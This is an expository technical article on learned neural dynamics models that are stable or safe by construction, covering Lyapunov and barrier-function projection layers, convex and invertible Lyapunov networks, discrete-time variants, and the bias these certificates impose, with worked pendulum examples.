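# Learned dynamics models that are stable or safe by construction, and the bias this introduces

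## What does it mean for a learned dynamics model to be stable or safe by construction?

A dynamics model is a function that predicts how a system will change from its current state. Engineers traditionally derive this function from physics, but they can also fit a neural network to measurements. A fitted network may predict well from moment to moment and still get a basic fact wrong, such as that a swinging object with friction eventually comes to rest. One line of research therefore builds the fact into the network. Such a model is called stable, or safe, by construction because its architecture includes a certificate, a function whose properties prove something about the system's behaviour, and the model satisfies that certificate whatever weights training produces.

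### The pendulum and its model

A damped pendulum is enough to define nearly everything that follows. Let θ be its angle from the hanging position. The angle alone does not settle what happens next, because a pendulum at the bottom of its arc may be moving left, moving right or standing still. Angle and angular velocity together do settle it, and this pair, x = (x₁, x₂) = (θ, θ̇), is the state. Li and Mitrai (2026), in *Learning interpretable and stable dynamical models via mixed-integer Lyapunov-constrained optimization*, write the pendulum, with every physical constant set to one, as

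ẋ₁ = x₂,  ẋ₂ = −sin x₁ − x₂.

The dot means rate of change. Gravity contributes −sin x₁ and friction contributes −x₂. The general form is ẋ = f(x). Much of the control literature uses discrete time instead, where x_{k+1} = f(x_k) gives the state one short step later. With a motor at the pivot, f also takes a control input u.

To learn f, an experimenter records N states xᵢ and their rates of change ẋᵢ, then adjusts the weights of a network f̂ to reduce the mean squared error (1/N) Σ ‖ẋᵢ − f̂(xᵢ)‖². *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives the discrete-time version as a common training objective. The error is computed only at the recorded states, so it does not directly constrain f̂ anywhere else.

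### Kinds of stability

An equilibrium is a state where f(x) = 0, so a system placed there stays there. The pendulum has one hanging straight down and one balanced upright, and if the angle does not wrap around, they recur at every multiple of π (Tedrake, 2024, *Underactuated Robotics*). The pendulum responds very differently to a small push in the two positions.

An equilibrium is stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay close. It is asymptotically stable if they also converge to it, and exponentially stable if they satisfy ‖x(t)‖ ≤ C‖x(0)‖e^(−λt) for some positive constants C and λ, where x is measured from the equilibrium. All three properties can hold locally, for starting states near the equilibrium. Asymptotic and exponential stability can also hold globally, for every starting state. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges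 to the equilibrium.

The hanging position is locally exponentially stable but not globally stable, because a pendulum balanced exactly upright never falls. This exception will be important below, even though no real pendulum balances exactly.

Contraction is a stronger property that compares trajectories with each other rather than with a resting point. It requires any two trajectories under the same input to converge. The pendulum is not contracting over its whole state space, because one copy hanging at rest and another balanced upright stay the same distance apart. Roboticists care about contraction when the task is to follow a moving reference.

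### Why a falling function proves convergence

Nobody has a simple formula for θ(t), even for the pendulum. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov's method, now more than a century old, avoids the need for one. It looks for an energy-like function V that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and falling along every trajectory. For the pendulum, mechanical energy is the obvious candidate:

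V(x) = (1 − cos x₁) + x₂²/2.

The chain rule gives the energy's rate of change as V̇ = ∇V(x)ᵀf(x) = x₂ sin x₁ + x₂(−sin x₁ − x₂) = −x₂². Energy therefore never increases, and friction reduces it whenever the pendulum is moving. It stops falling momentarily at the top of each swing, where the velocity is zero. Tedrake handles these moments with LaSalle's theorem. The pendulum cannot remain at zero velocity except at an equilibrium, so its energy starts falling again after each swing's top.

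Learned models usually rely on a stronger requirement, the decrease condition

∇V(x)ᵀf(x) ≤ −αV(x), with α > 0.

Convergence then takes three lines to prove. The condition makes e^(αt)V(x(t)) non-increasing, because its derivative is e^(αt)(V̇ + αV) ≤ 0. Hence V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0))e^(−αt). If V also lies between two bowls, ε‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ M‖x‖², then ε‖x(t)‖² ≤ M‖x(0)‖²e^(−αt), and taking square roots gives

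‖x(t)‖ ≤ √(M/ε) ‖x(0)‖ e^(−αt/2).

*Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* (Manek and Kolter, 2020) gives this argument with the looser constant M/ε. The argument does not involve solving the equation of motion.

The pendulum's energy fails the decrease condition at the top of each swing, where V is positive and V̇ is zero. The function V(x) = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² satisfies the condition with α = 0.5 for small enough swings, because near the hanging position its rate of change is −(x₁² + x₂²) plus terms of fourth order. Here ε is about 0.69 and M about 1.81, so the bound becomes ‖x(t)‖ ≤ 1.62‖x(0)‖e^(−t/4). A violation therefore shows only that the chosen V is not a certificate, since the same system can satisfy the condition with a different V.

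The level sets of V can also be used to find states inside the region of attraction. Since energy cannot rise, a pendulum that starts near the bottom with less energy than it needs to balance upright (2, in these units) can never go over the top and must settle.

### Safety and barrier functions

Unlike stability, safety requires that the system never enter a forbidden set of states, whether or not it settles anywhere. The underlying mathematical property is forward invariance. A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it.

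Suppose the pendulum must keep within one radian of vertical. The set of states with |x₁| ≤ 1 is not forward invariant, because a pendulum at exactly one radian and still moving outward will leave it. Being within the limit now is no assurance about the next moment. But the set of states near the bottom with energy at most 0.45 is forward invariant, and a pendulum with so little energy cannot reach one radian. The function h(x) = 0.45 − V(x), with V the mechanical energy, is nonnegative exactly on that set. It is a barrier function, and the condition that certifies it is

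∇h(x)ᵀf(x) ≥ −γh(x), with γ > 0.

Well inside the set, where h is large, the condition lets h fall. On the boundary, where h = 0, it forbids any fall at all, so trajectories cannot cross. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, point out that every Lyapunov function yields a whole family of barrier functions this way, one for each level. (They and Tedrake use the opposite sign, with the safe set where the function is at most zero.)

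### A good fit does not carry stability over

A network fitted closely to a stable system can still be unstable. For example, suppose a pendulum with very little friction follows ẋ₂ = −sin x₁ − 0.01x₂, and a model of it is exact except that the friction term has the wrong sign, +0.01x₂. For speeds up to one, the error in acceleration is at most 0.02, which measurement noise could easily hide. But the model's friction term adds energy instead of removing it, so a small swing doubles in about 22 periods, the time in which the real one halves.

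*Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows a related failure in a linear system with three state variables and noise-free measurements. The true system is passive, meaning roughly that it cannot give out more energy than it has taken in and stored. Standard software returned a model that had a 99.6% fit to the test data but was not passive. The paper's explanation is that infinitely many models fit a given set of trajectories about equally well, and these models can differ in any property the trajectories do not determine. If this happens with a linear model and noise-free data, there is no reason to expect a neural network to do better.

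### Why certifying a finished network is hard

One could train the network first and look for a Lyapunov function later. An asymptotically stable system always has one if it is reasonably smooth, but there is no general method for finding it, and Dawson and colleagues say that designing one by hand depends on intuition and luck. Sum-of-squares programming automates the search when the dynamics f and the Lyapunov function V are both polynomials. However, it scales badly with the number of state variables, and some stable polynomial systems, such as ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂, which is globally stable, have no polynomial Lyapunov function. In *SLyM* (2026), a language model proposes the symbolic terms of V and a separate optimiser computes their coefficients.

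Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every ReLU network, whether a linear system controlled by that network is globally asymptotically stable. (A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z).) The proof builds on the known undecidability of stability for systems x⁺ = sat(Dx), where D is a matrix and sat clips each coordinate to the range from −1 to 1. Since sat(z) = ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1, a network with one hidden layer can reproduce such a system exactly. The linear part of the controlled system drops out in this construction, so the result also covers a network used on its own as a discrete-time dynamics model.

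Undecidability means that no method works on every network, but a method can still succeed on a particular one. Even so, checking a proposed V is computationally hard. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hyperlyve* that the check is co-NP-complete when V is a ReLU network. A single state that violates the conditions is enough to reject V, but every known method of proving that no such state exists can take exponential time. Testing a million sampled states is not a proof, because a violation may lie between them. The *Hyperlyve* software divides the state space into regions on which V is affine and tests the regions in parallel. On the two-variable polynomial system above, a candidate with eight neurons produced sixteen regions and violated the conditions in ten of them, even though the system is stable.

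### Check, penalise or restrict

There are three ways to get a model with a certificate. One is to train the model as usual and then run a search of the kind just described. A successful search gives a proof about the model, but if the search fails, the modeller often cannot tell whether the model is unstable or the search was too weak.

To penalise violations, the modeller adds a term to the training loss at each sampled state, proportional to max(0, ∇V(x)ᵀf̂(x) + αV(x)), which is zero where the decrease condition holds. This soft constraint is easy to attach to a large network and often effective at the sampled states, but it guarantees nothing elsewhere. The contraction theorem in *Learning Stable Controlled Dynamical Systems via Input-Contraction Neural Differential Models* (2026) assumes that the penalty has reached exactly zero, which training seldom achieves. *LILAD* (2025) trains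 the dynamics and the Lyapunov function jointly, which satisfies the conditions for most training samples, and then attenuates the model's predictions to ensure the decrease. Li and Mitrai impose the conditions as strict constraints in an optimisation problem, but still only at the training points, and they warn that the resulting model may be unstable elsewhere.

Restricting the model class excludes violating models before training begins. Manek and Kolter start from an unconstrained network, the nominal model, and add a final layer that changes its output by the least amount needed to satisfy the decrease condition for a V trained alongside it. The constraint is hard, meaning that it holds at every state and for every setting of the weights, including the random initial weights. This approach also avoids the difficult search for a V that certifies fixed dynamics, since adjusting the dynamics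 to satisfy a given V is comparatively easy.

### Why robotics wants the restriction

Model-based reinforcement learning trains a controller partly on experience simulated with a learned model, which typically reduces the number of trials needed on the real machine. The simulated trajectories run for many steps, with each prediction feeding the next, and soon reach states outside the training data. An ordinary network's predictions are least constrained by data in those states, and a stability penalty applied at the training points doesn't guarantee stability there. If the model lets the simulated system gain energy from nowhere, the controller may well learn to exploit that energy. A model that is stable by construction rules out this kind of divergence, and it stays stable whenever new data change its weights, without being verified again.

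Building in stability can also help training. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) studies an unstable system that a known controller stabilises during data collection. Methods that simulate the candidate model without the controller diverged in every run. Restricting the search to models that the controller provably stabilises kept the simulations bounded, and none of the models from 40 runs destabilised the loop. Sivaranjani and colleagues add two broader reasons for such constraints: a constraint that the real system satisfies should reduce the amount of data needed, and many controller design methods provide guarantees only if the model has the right property.

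*Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (2025) gives the usual justification, that if a system is known to have a stable equilibrium, the model should reflect it. This justification depends on the knowledge being correct, because the architecture enforces its certificate either way.

### Whose stability?

Every guarantee so far applies to the model, f̂. Li and Mitrai note in a remark on verification that the identified model may differ from the true one, so its Lyapunov function may not be valid for the real system.

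Manek and Kolter's construction, which they test on a damped pendulum, makes the hanging position globally exponentially stable in the model. The real pendulum also has an upright equilibrium, where f(x) = 0. The decrease condition requires ∇V(x)ᵀf̂(x) ≤ −αV(x), and the right side is strictly negative at that point, so f̂(x) = 0 violates the condition for every choice of V. The model must therefore predict motion where the pendulum has none, however much data the experimenter collects there. This is a small example of bias toward certifiability, in which a fitted model moves away from the best fit because it must satisfy a certificate. A poorly chosen V can also cause this bias. When Li and Mitrai allowed V only two terms, although the pendulum's energy needs three, they recovered the wrong equations of motion even from noise-free data.

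If the real system lacks the property built into the model, how far does the constraint push the model from the data, and what, if anything, does the proof still establish about that system?

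## How does projection make a neural network obey its own Lyapunov function?

How far a certificate pushes a model from the data depends on how it changes the model's output. In Manek and Kolter's construction, a final layer makes one geometric correction to the output at each state. *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (Harting, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) calls this construction foundational.

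### The nearest allowed velocity

At a fixed state x away from the equilibrium, which the method places at the origin, V(x) is a number and ∇V(x) is a vector, so the decrease condition ∇V(x)ᵀv ≤ −αV(x) is a linear inequality in the velocity v. The velocities that satisfy it form a halfspace, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to ∇V(x). The condition sets a minimum speed for the downhill part of the motion and leaves motion along the level set of V unrestricted.

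Write r = ∇Vᵀf̂ + αV for the amount by which the nominal model's output f̂ violates the condition. If r ≤ 0, the layer passes f̂ through unchanged. If r > 0, the shortest way into the halfspace runs straight along −∇V. Subtracting λ∇V from f̂ lowers ∇Vᵀf̂ by λ‖∇V‖², so λ = r/‖∇V‖² just reaches the boundary. One formula covers both cases:

f(x) = f̂(x) − ∇V(x) · ReLU(∇V(x)ᵀf̂(x) + αV(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖².

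No allowed velocity is closer to f̂ than the layer's output. Any allowed v satisfies ∇Vᵀ(f̂ − v) ≥ r, so, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ‖f̂ − v‖ ≥ r/‖∇V‖, which is the length of the layer's correction.

Suppose V = x₁² + x₂², α = 1, and the nominal velocity at the state (1, 0) is (0.5, 1). Then V = 1 and ∇V = (2, 0), so the violation is r = 1 + 1 = 2. The layer subtracts (2, 0) · 2/4 = (1, 0) and returns (−0.5, 1). This changes the outward speed of 0.5 to an inward speed of 0.5, the slowest the condition allows, and keeps the sideways speed at 1. If the nominal velocity were (−0.8, 1), the layer would leave it unchanged.

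### Building V

The layer itself takes a few lines of code. Most of the design work goes into V, which must be zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, with a gradient that vanishes nowhere else, for every setting of its weights. Manek and Kolter start from an input-convex neural network (ICNN), whose output is a convex function of its input:

z₁ = σ₀(W₀x + b₀),  zᵢ₊₁ = σᵢ(Uᵢzᵢ + Wᵢx + bᵢ),  g(x) = z_k.

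The entries of each Uᵢ are positive, and each activation σᵢ is convex and non-decreasing. This makes every layer convex in x, because a positive combination of convex functions plus a linear function of x is convex, and applying a non-decreasing convex function preserves convexity. The entries of the Wᵢ may have either sign because the Wᵢ act directly on x.

A convex function can have its lowest point anywhere, though. Dropping the biases would pin the minimum to the origin but would exclude many useful functions, and finding the minimum afresh during training would be expensive. The paper's solution is

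V(x) = σ(g(x) − g(0)) + ε‖x‖²,

with a small constant ε > 0. Subtracting g(0) makes V(0) = 0. Wherever g dips below g(0), σ returns zero and the quadratic term takes over, so V is at least ε‖x‖² everywhere. The sum is still convex.

The activation σ is a smoothed ReLU, equal to 0 for z ≤ 0, z²/(2d) for 0 < z < d, and z − d/2 for z ≥ d. An ordinary ReLU would leave kinks where V has no gradient. Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), is smooth but equals log 2 at zero, which would make V(0) positive. The smoothed ReLU also never exceeds z²/(2d), so if the network g changes by at most L per unit of distance, then V(x) ≤ M‖x‖² with M = ε + L²/(2d).

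Convexity is a stronger demand than stability makes. Suppose a trajectory starts at a point c and later passes through two points a and b that lie on a straight line on either side of c. Any Lyapunov function must then be higher at c than at both a and b, and no convex function can be. For such systems the paper offers an optional warp, an invertible and continuously differentiable map F applied before the ICNN:

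V(x) = σ(g(F(x)) − g(F(0))) + ε‖x‖².

The paper argues that the warped term in this version has no stray minima, but adding the unwarped quadratic term can create one. For example, F could bend the region where the first term is zero into a horseshoe, with the origin at one tip. Inside the other arm, V equals ε‖x‖², so it falls toward the point of that arm nearest the origin. Moving closer to the origin from that point would mean leaving the horseshoe, which increases the first term. If ε is small enough, V therefore has a second minimum there. Applying F to the quadratic term as well removes the problem, provided the Jacobian of F (its matrix of derivatives) is invertible everywhere.

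### What a second critical point does

At a critical point other than the origin, ∇V = 0 and V > 0, so the decrease condition becomes 0 ≤ −αV, which no velocity satisfies. The halfspace of allowed velocities is therefore empty, and the projection formula divides by zero.

The problem also affects nearby states. *PolarNet* (Zhong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the one-dimensional example V(x) = x² + sin²(πx), which is positive away from zero but has a local minimum near x = 0.90. V decreases toward this minimum from both sides, so the condition forces nearby states toward it. The required speed is at least αV/|V′|, which grows without limit as the slope flattens. The state ends up at the minimum, where the model has no defined velocity, and never reaches the origin.

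Zhong and colleagues are concerned with a different setting, in which a controller and a V train together under a penalty at sampled states. There the failure is quieter. The penalty max(0, V̇) can be zero at every sample while the system sits at the stray minimum, so training has nothing left to correct. Their remedy would serve a projection layer equally well. They define

V(x) = ‖Ψ(x)‖²,

where Ψ is a smooth invertible map with Ψ(0) = 0. The gradient is 2DΨ(x)ᵀΨ(x), where DΨ is the Jacobian. Since DΨ is invertible, the gradient vanishes only where Ψ(x) = 0, which is the origin. The level sets are spheres that Ψ has bent out of shape, so they need not be convex.

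Ψ is a stack of four coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two halves, a and b, keeps a, and replaces b with e^{s(a)}b + t(a), where s and t are ordinary networks and the multiplication is coordinate by coordinate. Because a is unchanged, subtracting t(a) and dividing by e^{s(a)} recovers b, whatever s and t are. Leaving the biases out of t ensures Ψ(0) = 0.

Zhong and colleagues also proved that this form is general. Under a mild condition at the origin, every smooth function with a single critical point and bounded sublevel sets can be written as ‖Ψ(x)‖². Every asymptotically stable equilibrium of a locally Lipschitz system has a Lyapunov function with a single critical point on its region of attraction, so requiring a single critical point rules out none of these systems. (Locally Lipschitz means that near any state, velocity changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance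 moved.)

Experiments with PolarNet support the narrower claim about training. In a test on four two-dimensional surfaces, it fitted the one with a single minimum about as well as three older architectures did. On surfaces with several minima, the older networks reproduced the extra minima and PolarNet, as intended, did not. The next test was a control problem designed to cause the failure. An existing method learned a V with several minima and failed to stabilise the system. Replacing its network with PolarNet, with the other settings unchanged, produced a controller that stabilised the system across the whole test region. A second method gave similar results. These tests do not show how often the failure occurs on problems not designed to cause it.

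Cheng, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *Learning Stable and Passive Neural Differential Equations*, enforced a single critical point before PolarNet, although the PolarNet paper calls its architecture the first to do so. They used V(x) = ½‖g(x)‖², where g is a bi-Lipschitz network, meaning that it stretches distances by at least a factor μ and at most a factor ν, both chosen by the modeller. The network is therefore invertible, and if the equilibrium is at the origin, V lies between ½μ²‖x‖² and ½ν²‖x‖². *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) explains that functions of this type satisfy a condition weaker than convexity that still rules out local minima that are not global, and that their sublevel sets can be deformed continuously into a ball.

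### From the layer to convergence

The convergence argument for a general V required V to lie between two bowls and the decrease condition to hold at every state. For the convex V, the bowls are ε‖x‖² and M‖x‖², with the M found above. The layer enforces the decrease condition wherever ∇V is nonzero, and convexity and the lower bowl ensure that ∇V is nonzero everywhere except the origin. A convex function lies on or above its tangent planes, so 0 = V(0) ≥ V(x) − ∇V(x)ᵀx. Rearranging gives ∇V(x)ᵀx ≥ V(x) ≥ ε‖x‖², and therefore ‖∇V(x)‖ ≥ ε‖x‖.

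Along a trajectory of the model,

V̇ = ∇Vᵀf = ∇Vᵀf̂ − ReLU(∇Vᵀf̂ + αV) ≤ −αV.

The bound derived earlier for a general V therefore applies:

‖x(t)‖ ≤ √(M/ε) ‖x(0)‖ e^(−αt/2).

Manek and Kolter's bound has the constant M/ε where it should have √(M/ε), because the last line of their derivation takes the square root of everything else. Their bound is still true, since M is at least ε, but it is looser. When M/ε = 100, it allows the state to get 100 times as far from the equilibrium as it started before decaying, while the correct constant allows only 10 times.

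The proof assumes only that the weights are finite and the entries of the Uᵢ are positive. Passing free parameters through softplus keeps those entries positive. The proof uses no data, so an untrained model is as stable as a trained one. In a two-dimensional example, f̂ and V had PyTorch's default random weights. The nominal field was arbitrary, but after projection every trajectory led to the origin.

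### Training both networks on prediction error

The training loss is the mean squared error of the layer's output, with no stability term and no target for V. *Learning Stabilizable Deep Dynamics Models* (Kashima, Yoshiuchi and Kawano, 2022) describes the training procedure, which is to draw a batch of recorded states, compute the error, and take a gradient step in the weights of f̂ and V together.

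V receives a training signal only where the nominal model f̂ violates the Lyapunov condition. Where f̂ satisfies the condition with some margin, f equals f̂, and a small change in V does not affect f. Where the projection layer is active, f depends on both V(x) and ∇V(x), so a gradient step reshapes the level sets of V to move the projected velocity toward the measured one.

The signal to f̂ is also incomplete. Let n = ∇V/‖∇V‖ be the uphill direction. Where the layer is active,

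f = f̂ − n(nᵀf̂ + αV/‖∇V‖),

and the derivative of f with respect to f̂ is I − nnᵀ, which deletes the component along n. The sideways part of f̂ trains normally, while the uphill part gets no signal from that state. Suppose the real system loses energy faster than the condition requires, but f̂ happens to start out gaining energy. The layer's output then sits on the boundary of the halfspace, too slow in the downhill direction, and no small change in f̂ at that state reduces the error. Only a change in V, or training at neighbouring states, can free it. An ordinary ReLU unit has the same kind of dead zone.

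Training is not guaranteed to find the best pair either. Manek and Kolter point out that even for a linear model ẋ = Ax with V = xᵀQx, the constraint AᵀQ + QA + αQ ⪯ 0 is convex in A and Q separately but not jointly. The modeller must also fix α before knowing V. Sochopoulos, Gienger and Vijayakumar (2024) warn in *Learning Deep Dynamical Systems using Stable Neural ODEs* that if α is large, there may be no V that falls at that rate along the desired trajectories.

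The layer also slows prediction, because V and its gradient must be computed each time. For this reason, *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models for Partially Observed or Delayed Dynamical Systems* (2021) keeps the same convex V but moves the condition into the loss, which removes the hard guarantee.

### Pendulums and video textures

Manek and Kolter tested the method on simulated pendulums with up to eight rigid links. The nominal network had two hidden layers of 100 units, and V had two of 60. With one link, the learned model tracked the simulated motion over long periods. With eight links (sixteen state variables), the errors of both the stable model and an unconstrained network grew at first. Over a run of 999 steps, the unconstrained network's error kept growing, while the stable model's shrank toward the end.

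All these pendulums were damped, so the assumption of a stable hanging position was true. The real pendulum comes to rest hanging down and the model must too, so the error between them goes to zero however badly the model predicts the swinging before that. This makes the late improvement less impressive. The early part of the run is a better test of the learned dynamics, and the stable model's error grew there too.

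The conference reviewers liked the theory in Manek and Kolter's paper but were less satisfied with the experiments. The paper compared the method only with a plain network, not with penalty methods or even clipped weights, and its plots had no error bars. One reviewer asked how the method would handle noise, a system with no equilibrium, or a pendulum link that starts upright, where the model has to predict motion that a real pendulum does not have.

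The other experiment concerned video textures, short clips of repetitive natural motion. An encoder compressed each frame to a latent state of 320 numbers, the stable model predicted how that state would change, and a decoder converted the prediction into a frame. The networks were trained together to reconstruct the current frame and predict the next. Video was then generated by encoding one frame and running the model forward from it. An unconstrained network soon diverged and produced a static image, while the stable one kept producing realistic frames over long runs. The paper reports no numerical measure of quality. Global stability may also be the wrong assumption here, because the guarantee, taken literally, sends every latent trajectory to the origin, so every generated clip must eventually freeze on the same frame.

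Cheng and colleagues later compared three stable models on a damped double pendulum, each with about 15,000 parameters and 2,000 training samples. Their own model had the lowest training and test error, and its simulated trajectories converged to the true ones. A projection model with an ICNN settled at a wrong equilibrium from some starting states. By the paper's description, this model used the ICNN directly as V, and Cheng and colleagues say it is unclear how to make such a V zero at a known equilibrium. Manek and Kolter do this by subtracting g(0) and applying σ. The comparison therefore shows what happens without that shift and is only weak evidence about Manek and Kolter's full construction.

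### Discrete time and noise

The guarantee holds for exact solutions of ẋ = f(x), but a computer approximates them with finite steps. In the worked example, a straight step of length h from (1, 0) at velocity (−0.5, 1) ends at (1 − 0.5h, h), where V = 1 − h + 1.25h². If h is above 0.8, V ends up higher than its starting value of 1. Smaller steps avoid this, but many models predict the next sample directly, so their steps can't be made smaller.

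Lawrence, Loewen and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics*, built a version for such models. The requirement becomes V(x_{k+1}) ≤ βV(x_k) for a fixed β between 0 and 1. The allowed next states fill a sublevel set of V, which has a curved boundary, and the nearest point on it generally has no simple formula. So instead of projecting, they shrink the predicted next state toward the origin. If f̂(x) already satisfies the requirement, it stands. Otherwise the model outputs γf̂(x), with

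γ = βV(x) / V(f̂(x)) < 1.

For a convex V with V(0) = 0, V(γy) ≤ γV(y). Setting y = f̂(x) gives V(γf̂(x)) ≤ βV(x), as required.

This rule usually shrinks the prediction too much. Take V = x₁² + x₂² and β = 0.81, with current state (1, 0) and predicted next state (0.9, 0.9). The prediction has V = 1.62 and the limit is 0.81, so γ = 0.5 and the output is (0.45, 0.45), where V is 0.405. A factor of about 0.71 would have been enough. Lawrence and colleagues' more general version finds that factor by solving V(γf̂(x)) = βV(x) with Newton's method, switching to bisection when a step leaves the interval from 0 to 1. A solution always exists, even if V is not convex, because V is above the limit at γ = 1 and zero at γ = 0. If V also keeps increasing along every ray from the origin, the solution is unique and varies continuously with the state. The gradients for training can be computed with the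 implicit function theorem, without differentiating through the solver's iterations.

On a two-variable nonlinear system sampled every 0.1 time units, two models with a convex V and the simple rule strayed from the true trajectories, while a model with a non-convex V and the solver followed them more closely. The experiment changed both the shape of V and the shrinking rule, so we can't tell how much of the extra error came from convexity and how much from overshrinking.

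For noisy systems, Lawrence and colleagues use a mixture density network, which outputs a probability distribution for the next state as a weighted sum of Gaussians. They apply the shrinking rule to the distribution's mean and scale the covariance so that the variance is at most proportional to V at that mean. The expected squared distance from the origin is the squared length of the mean plus the total variance, so a falling V limits both terms.

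This result requires the noise to vanish at the equilibrium, which excludes a robot arm that vibrates slightly while holding still. It also requires V to fall from one mean to the next. The previous mean is unavailable in training, so the paper compares the new mean with the observed state instead, and it warns that doing this over a whole simulated trajectory may not preserve stability. This can fail even in one variable. If the next state has mean √β·x and variance cβx², its expected square is β(1 + c)x², which exceeds x² whenever c > 1/β − 1. With β = 0.9, the expected square grows when c is above about 0.11. In the paper's test on a stochastic differential equation, the stable model outperformed a standard mixture density network on 20 unseen trajectories. The noise in that system vanished at the origin, so the built-in assumption was true here too.

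### Trouble at the equilibrium

The continuous-time layer can be discontinuous at the origin, where the system is supposed to come to rest. Its correction contains the factor ∇V/‖∇V‖², whose length, 1/‖∇V‖, diverges as x approaches the origin. Multiplying this factor by the violation gives a correction of finite size, equal to nᵀf̂ + αV/‖∇V‖ when that is positive and zero otherwise, where n = ∇V/‖∇V‖. The second term goes to zero at the origin. But the direction n depends on the side from which the state approaches, and if f̂(0) is not zero, so does the velocity.

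If the nominal model always outputs (1, 0) and V = x₁² + x₂², the projected model is discontinuous at the origin. Just left of the origin, moving right decreases V, so the layer leaves the velocity at (1, 0). Just right of it, moving right increases V, so the layer reduces the velocity to nearly zero. At the origin itself, the formula gives 0/0. The convergence bound still holds for a trajectory approaching the origin, but the origin is not an equilibrium of the model in any useful sense.

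*Stable Robot Motions on Manifolds* (2025) describes the practical effects. A solver that lands within rounding error of the equilibrium meets the jump and gets thrown off it. Some training runs aborted, and in others the equilibrium seemed to drift. The remedy is to make the nominal model vanish at the equilibrium, for example by using f̂(x) − f̂(0). Kashima and colleagues had already assumed f̂(0) = 0 in 2022. They noted that f is then zero at the origin and locally Lipschitz away from it, which Manek and Kolter had not stated. (The discrete-time rule is more forgiving. As x approaches the origin βV(x) goes to zero, so the shrinking drives the next state to zero even if f̂(0) is not.)

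Harting and colleagues object that the projected dynamics are not locally Lipschitz near the equilibrium, because ∇V/‖∇V‖² diverges there, so solutions may not exist or may not be unique. This objection holds for an arbitrary f̂. For their own Zubov projection layer, which is for systems with a limited region of attraction, they prove that the problem does not occur if the nominal model is zero at the origin and two ratios stay bounded there. The analogous ratios for Manek and Kolter's layer are ‖f̂‖/‖∇V‖ and αV/‖∇V‖². If f̂ is smooth and zero at the origin, the bounds ‖∇V‖ ≥ ε‖x‖ and V ≤ M‖x‖² keep both ratios bounded, and essentially the same proof works. However, the limits on these ratios contain 1/ε and M/ε², so when ε is very small, the velocity can still change sharply near the equilibrium and force a solver to take tiny steps.

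Another repair, used by Sochopoulos and colleagues, adds a small constant δ to the denominator and a matching term to the numerator, so that the correction is finite even at a stray critical point. Where the correction acts at full strength, V falls at the rate α‖∇V‖²/(‖∇V‖² + δ) instead of α, and that rate drops to zero wherever the gradient does. This weakens the guarantee, so they prove convergence only to a region of low V around the intended resting points or to one of the stray critical points.

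Cheng and colleagues avoid the division altogether. Their model is

ẋ = [J(x) − R(x)]∇V(x),

where J and R are matrices that neural networks produce. J is skew-symmetric (Jᵀ = −J), so it moves the state along the level sets of V, and R is symmetric with every eigenvalue at least η > 0, so it moves the state downhill. The velocity is automatically zero at the equilibrium because ∇V is. The decrease is V̇ = −∇VᵀR∇V ≤ −η‖∇V‖² ≤ −2ημ²V, which gives ‖x(t)‖ ≤ (ν/μ)‖x(0)‖e^(−ημ²t). With the double-pendulum settings, μ = 0.1, ν = 2 and η = 0.01, the bound allows a twentyfold excursion and a decay rate of 0.0001 per second. It takes more than eight hours to fall back to the starting distance, although the trained model settled within the simulated run.

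## How is a barrier function built into a learned model?

Manek and Kolter's layer moves each predicted velocity to the nearest one that lowers V fast enough. The same layer enforces safety if a barrier function h takes the place of V and the condition becomes

∇h(x)ᵀf(x) ≥ −γh(x), with γ > 0.

The proof of forward invariance mirrors the proof of convergence. Along a trajectory, e^(γt)h(x(t)) has the derivative e^(γt)(ḣ + γh), which the condition makes nonnegative, so h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0))e^(−γt). A trajectory that starts in the safe set, where h ≥ 0, therefore never leaves it. If a trajectory starts outside, where h is negative, the bound forces h back toward zero. *Robust Learning of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Safety and Stability Properties* (Salehi, Rotithor and Dani, 2022) uses this for robustness, so that the model brings the state back if a disturbance pushes it out of the safe set.

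### The barrier projection

At a fixed state the allowed velocities again form a halfspace, this time on the side toward which ∇h points. Suppose the nominal velocity f̂ misses it by r = −∇hᵀf̂ − γh > 0. The shortest way in runs along ∇h, and adding ∇h · r/‖∇h‖² just reaches the edge. So the layer is

f(x) = f̂(x) + ∇h(x) · ReLU(−∇h(x)ᵀf̂(x) − γh(x)) / ‖∇h(x)‖².

A system with one state variable x that must stay between −1 and 1 can use h = 1 − x² with γ = 1. At x = 0.9, h is 0.19 and its slope is −1.8, so the condition on the velocity v is −1.8v ≥ −0.19, or v ≤ 0.106. If the nominal model predicts 0.5, the violation is 0.9 − 0.19 = 0.71, and the layer subtracts 0.71/1.8 ≈ 0.394 to return 0.106. At x = 0.99 the limit is 0.010. If the nominal model always predicts 0.5, x increases at that speed until x ≈ 0.62, then slows and approaches 1 without reaching it.

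The constant γ determines how early the slowing starts. With γ = 10, it starts at x ≈ 0.95, so the prediction at x = 0.9 is unchanged. A small γ can distort the model of a safe system. For example, a system that runs at 0.5 up to x = 0.95 and then brakes hard never leaves the set, but the model with γ = 1 cannot reproduce it. A large γ requires short solver steps, because near the boundary a straight step longer than about 1/γ jumps out of the set.

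### What changes from the Lyapunov case

Nobody knows the right V in advance, so Manek and Kolter train it. The designer usually supplies h, because h expresses a requirement, such as a joint limit or the outline of an obstacle. Training then adjusts only f̂ and perhaps γ.

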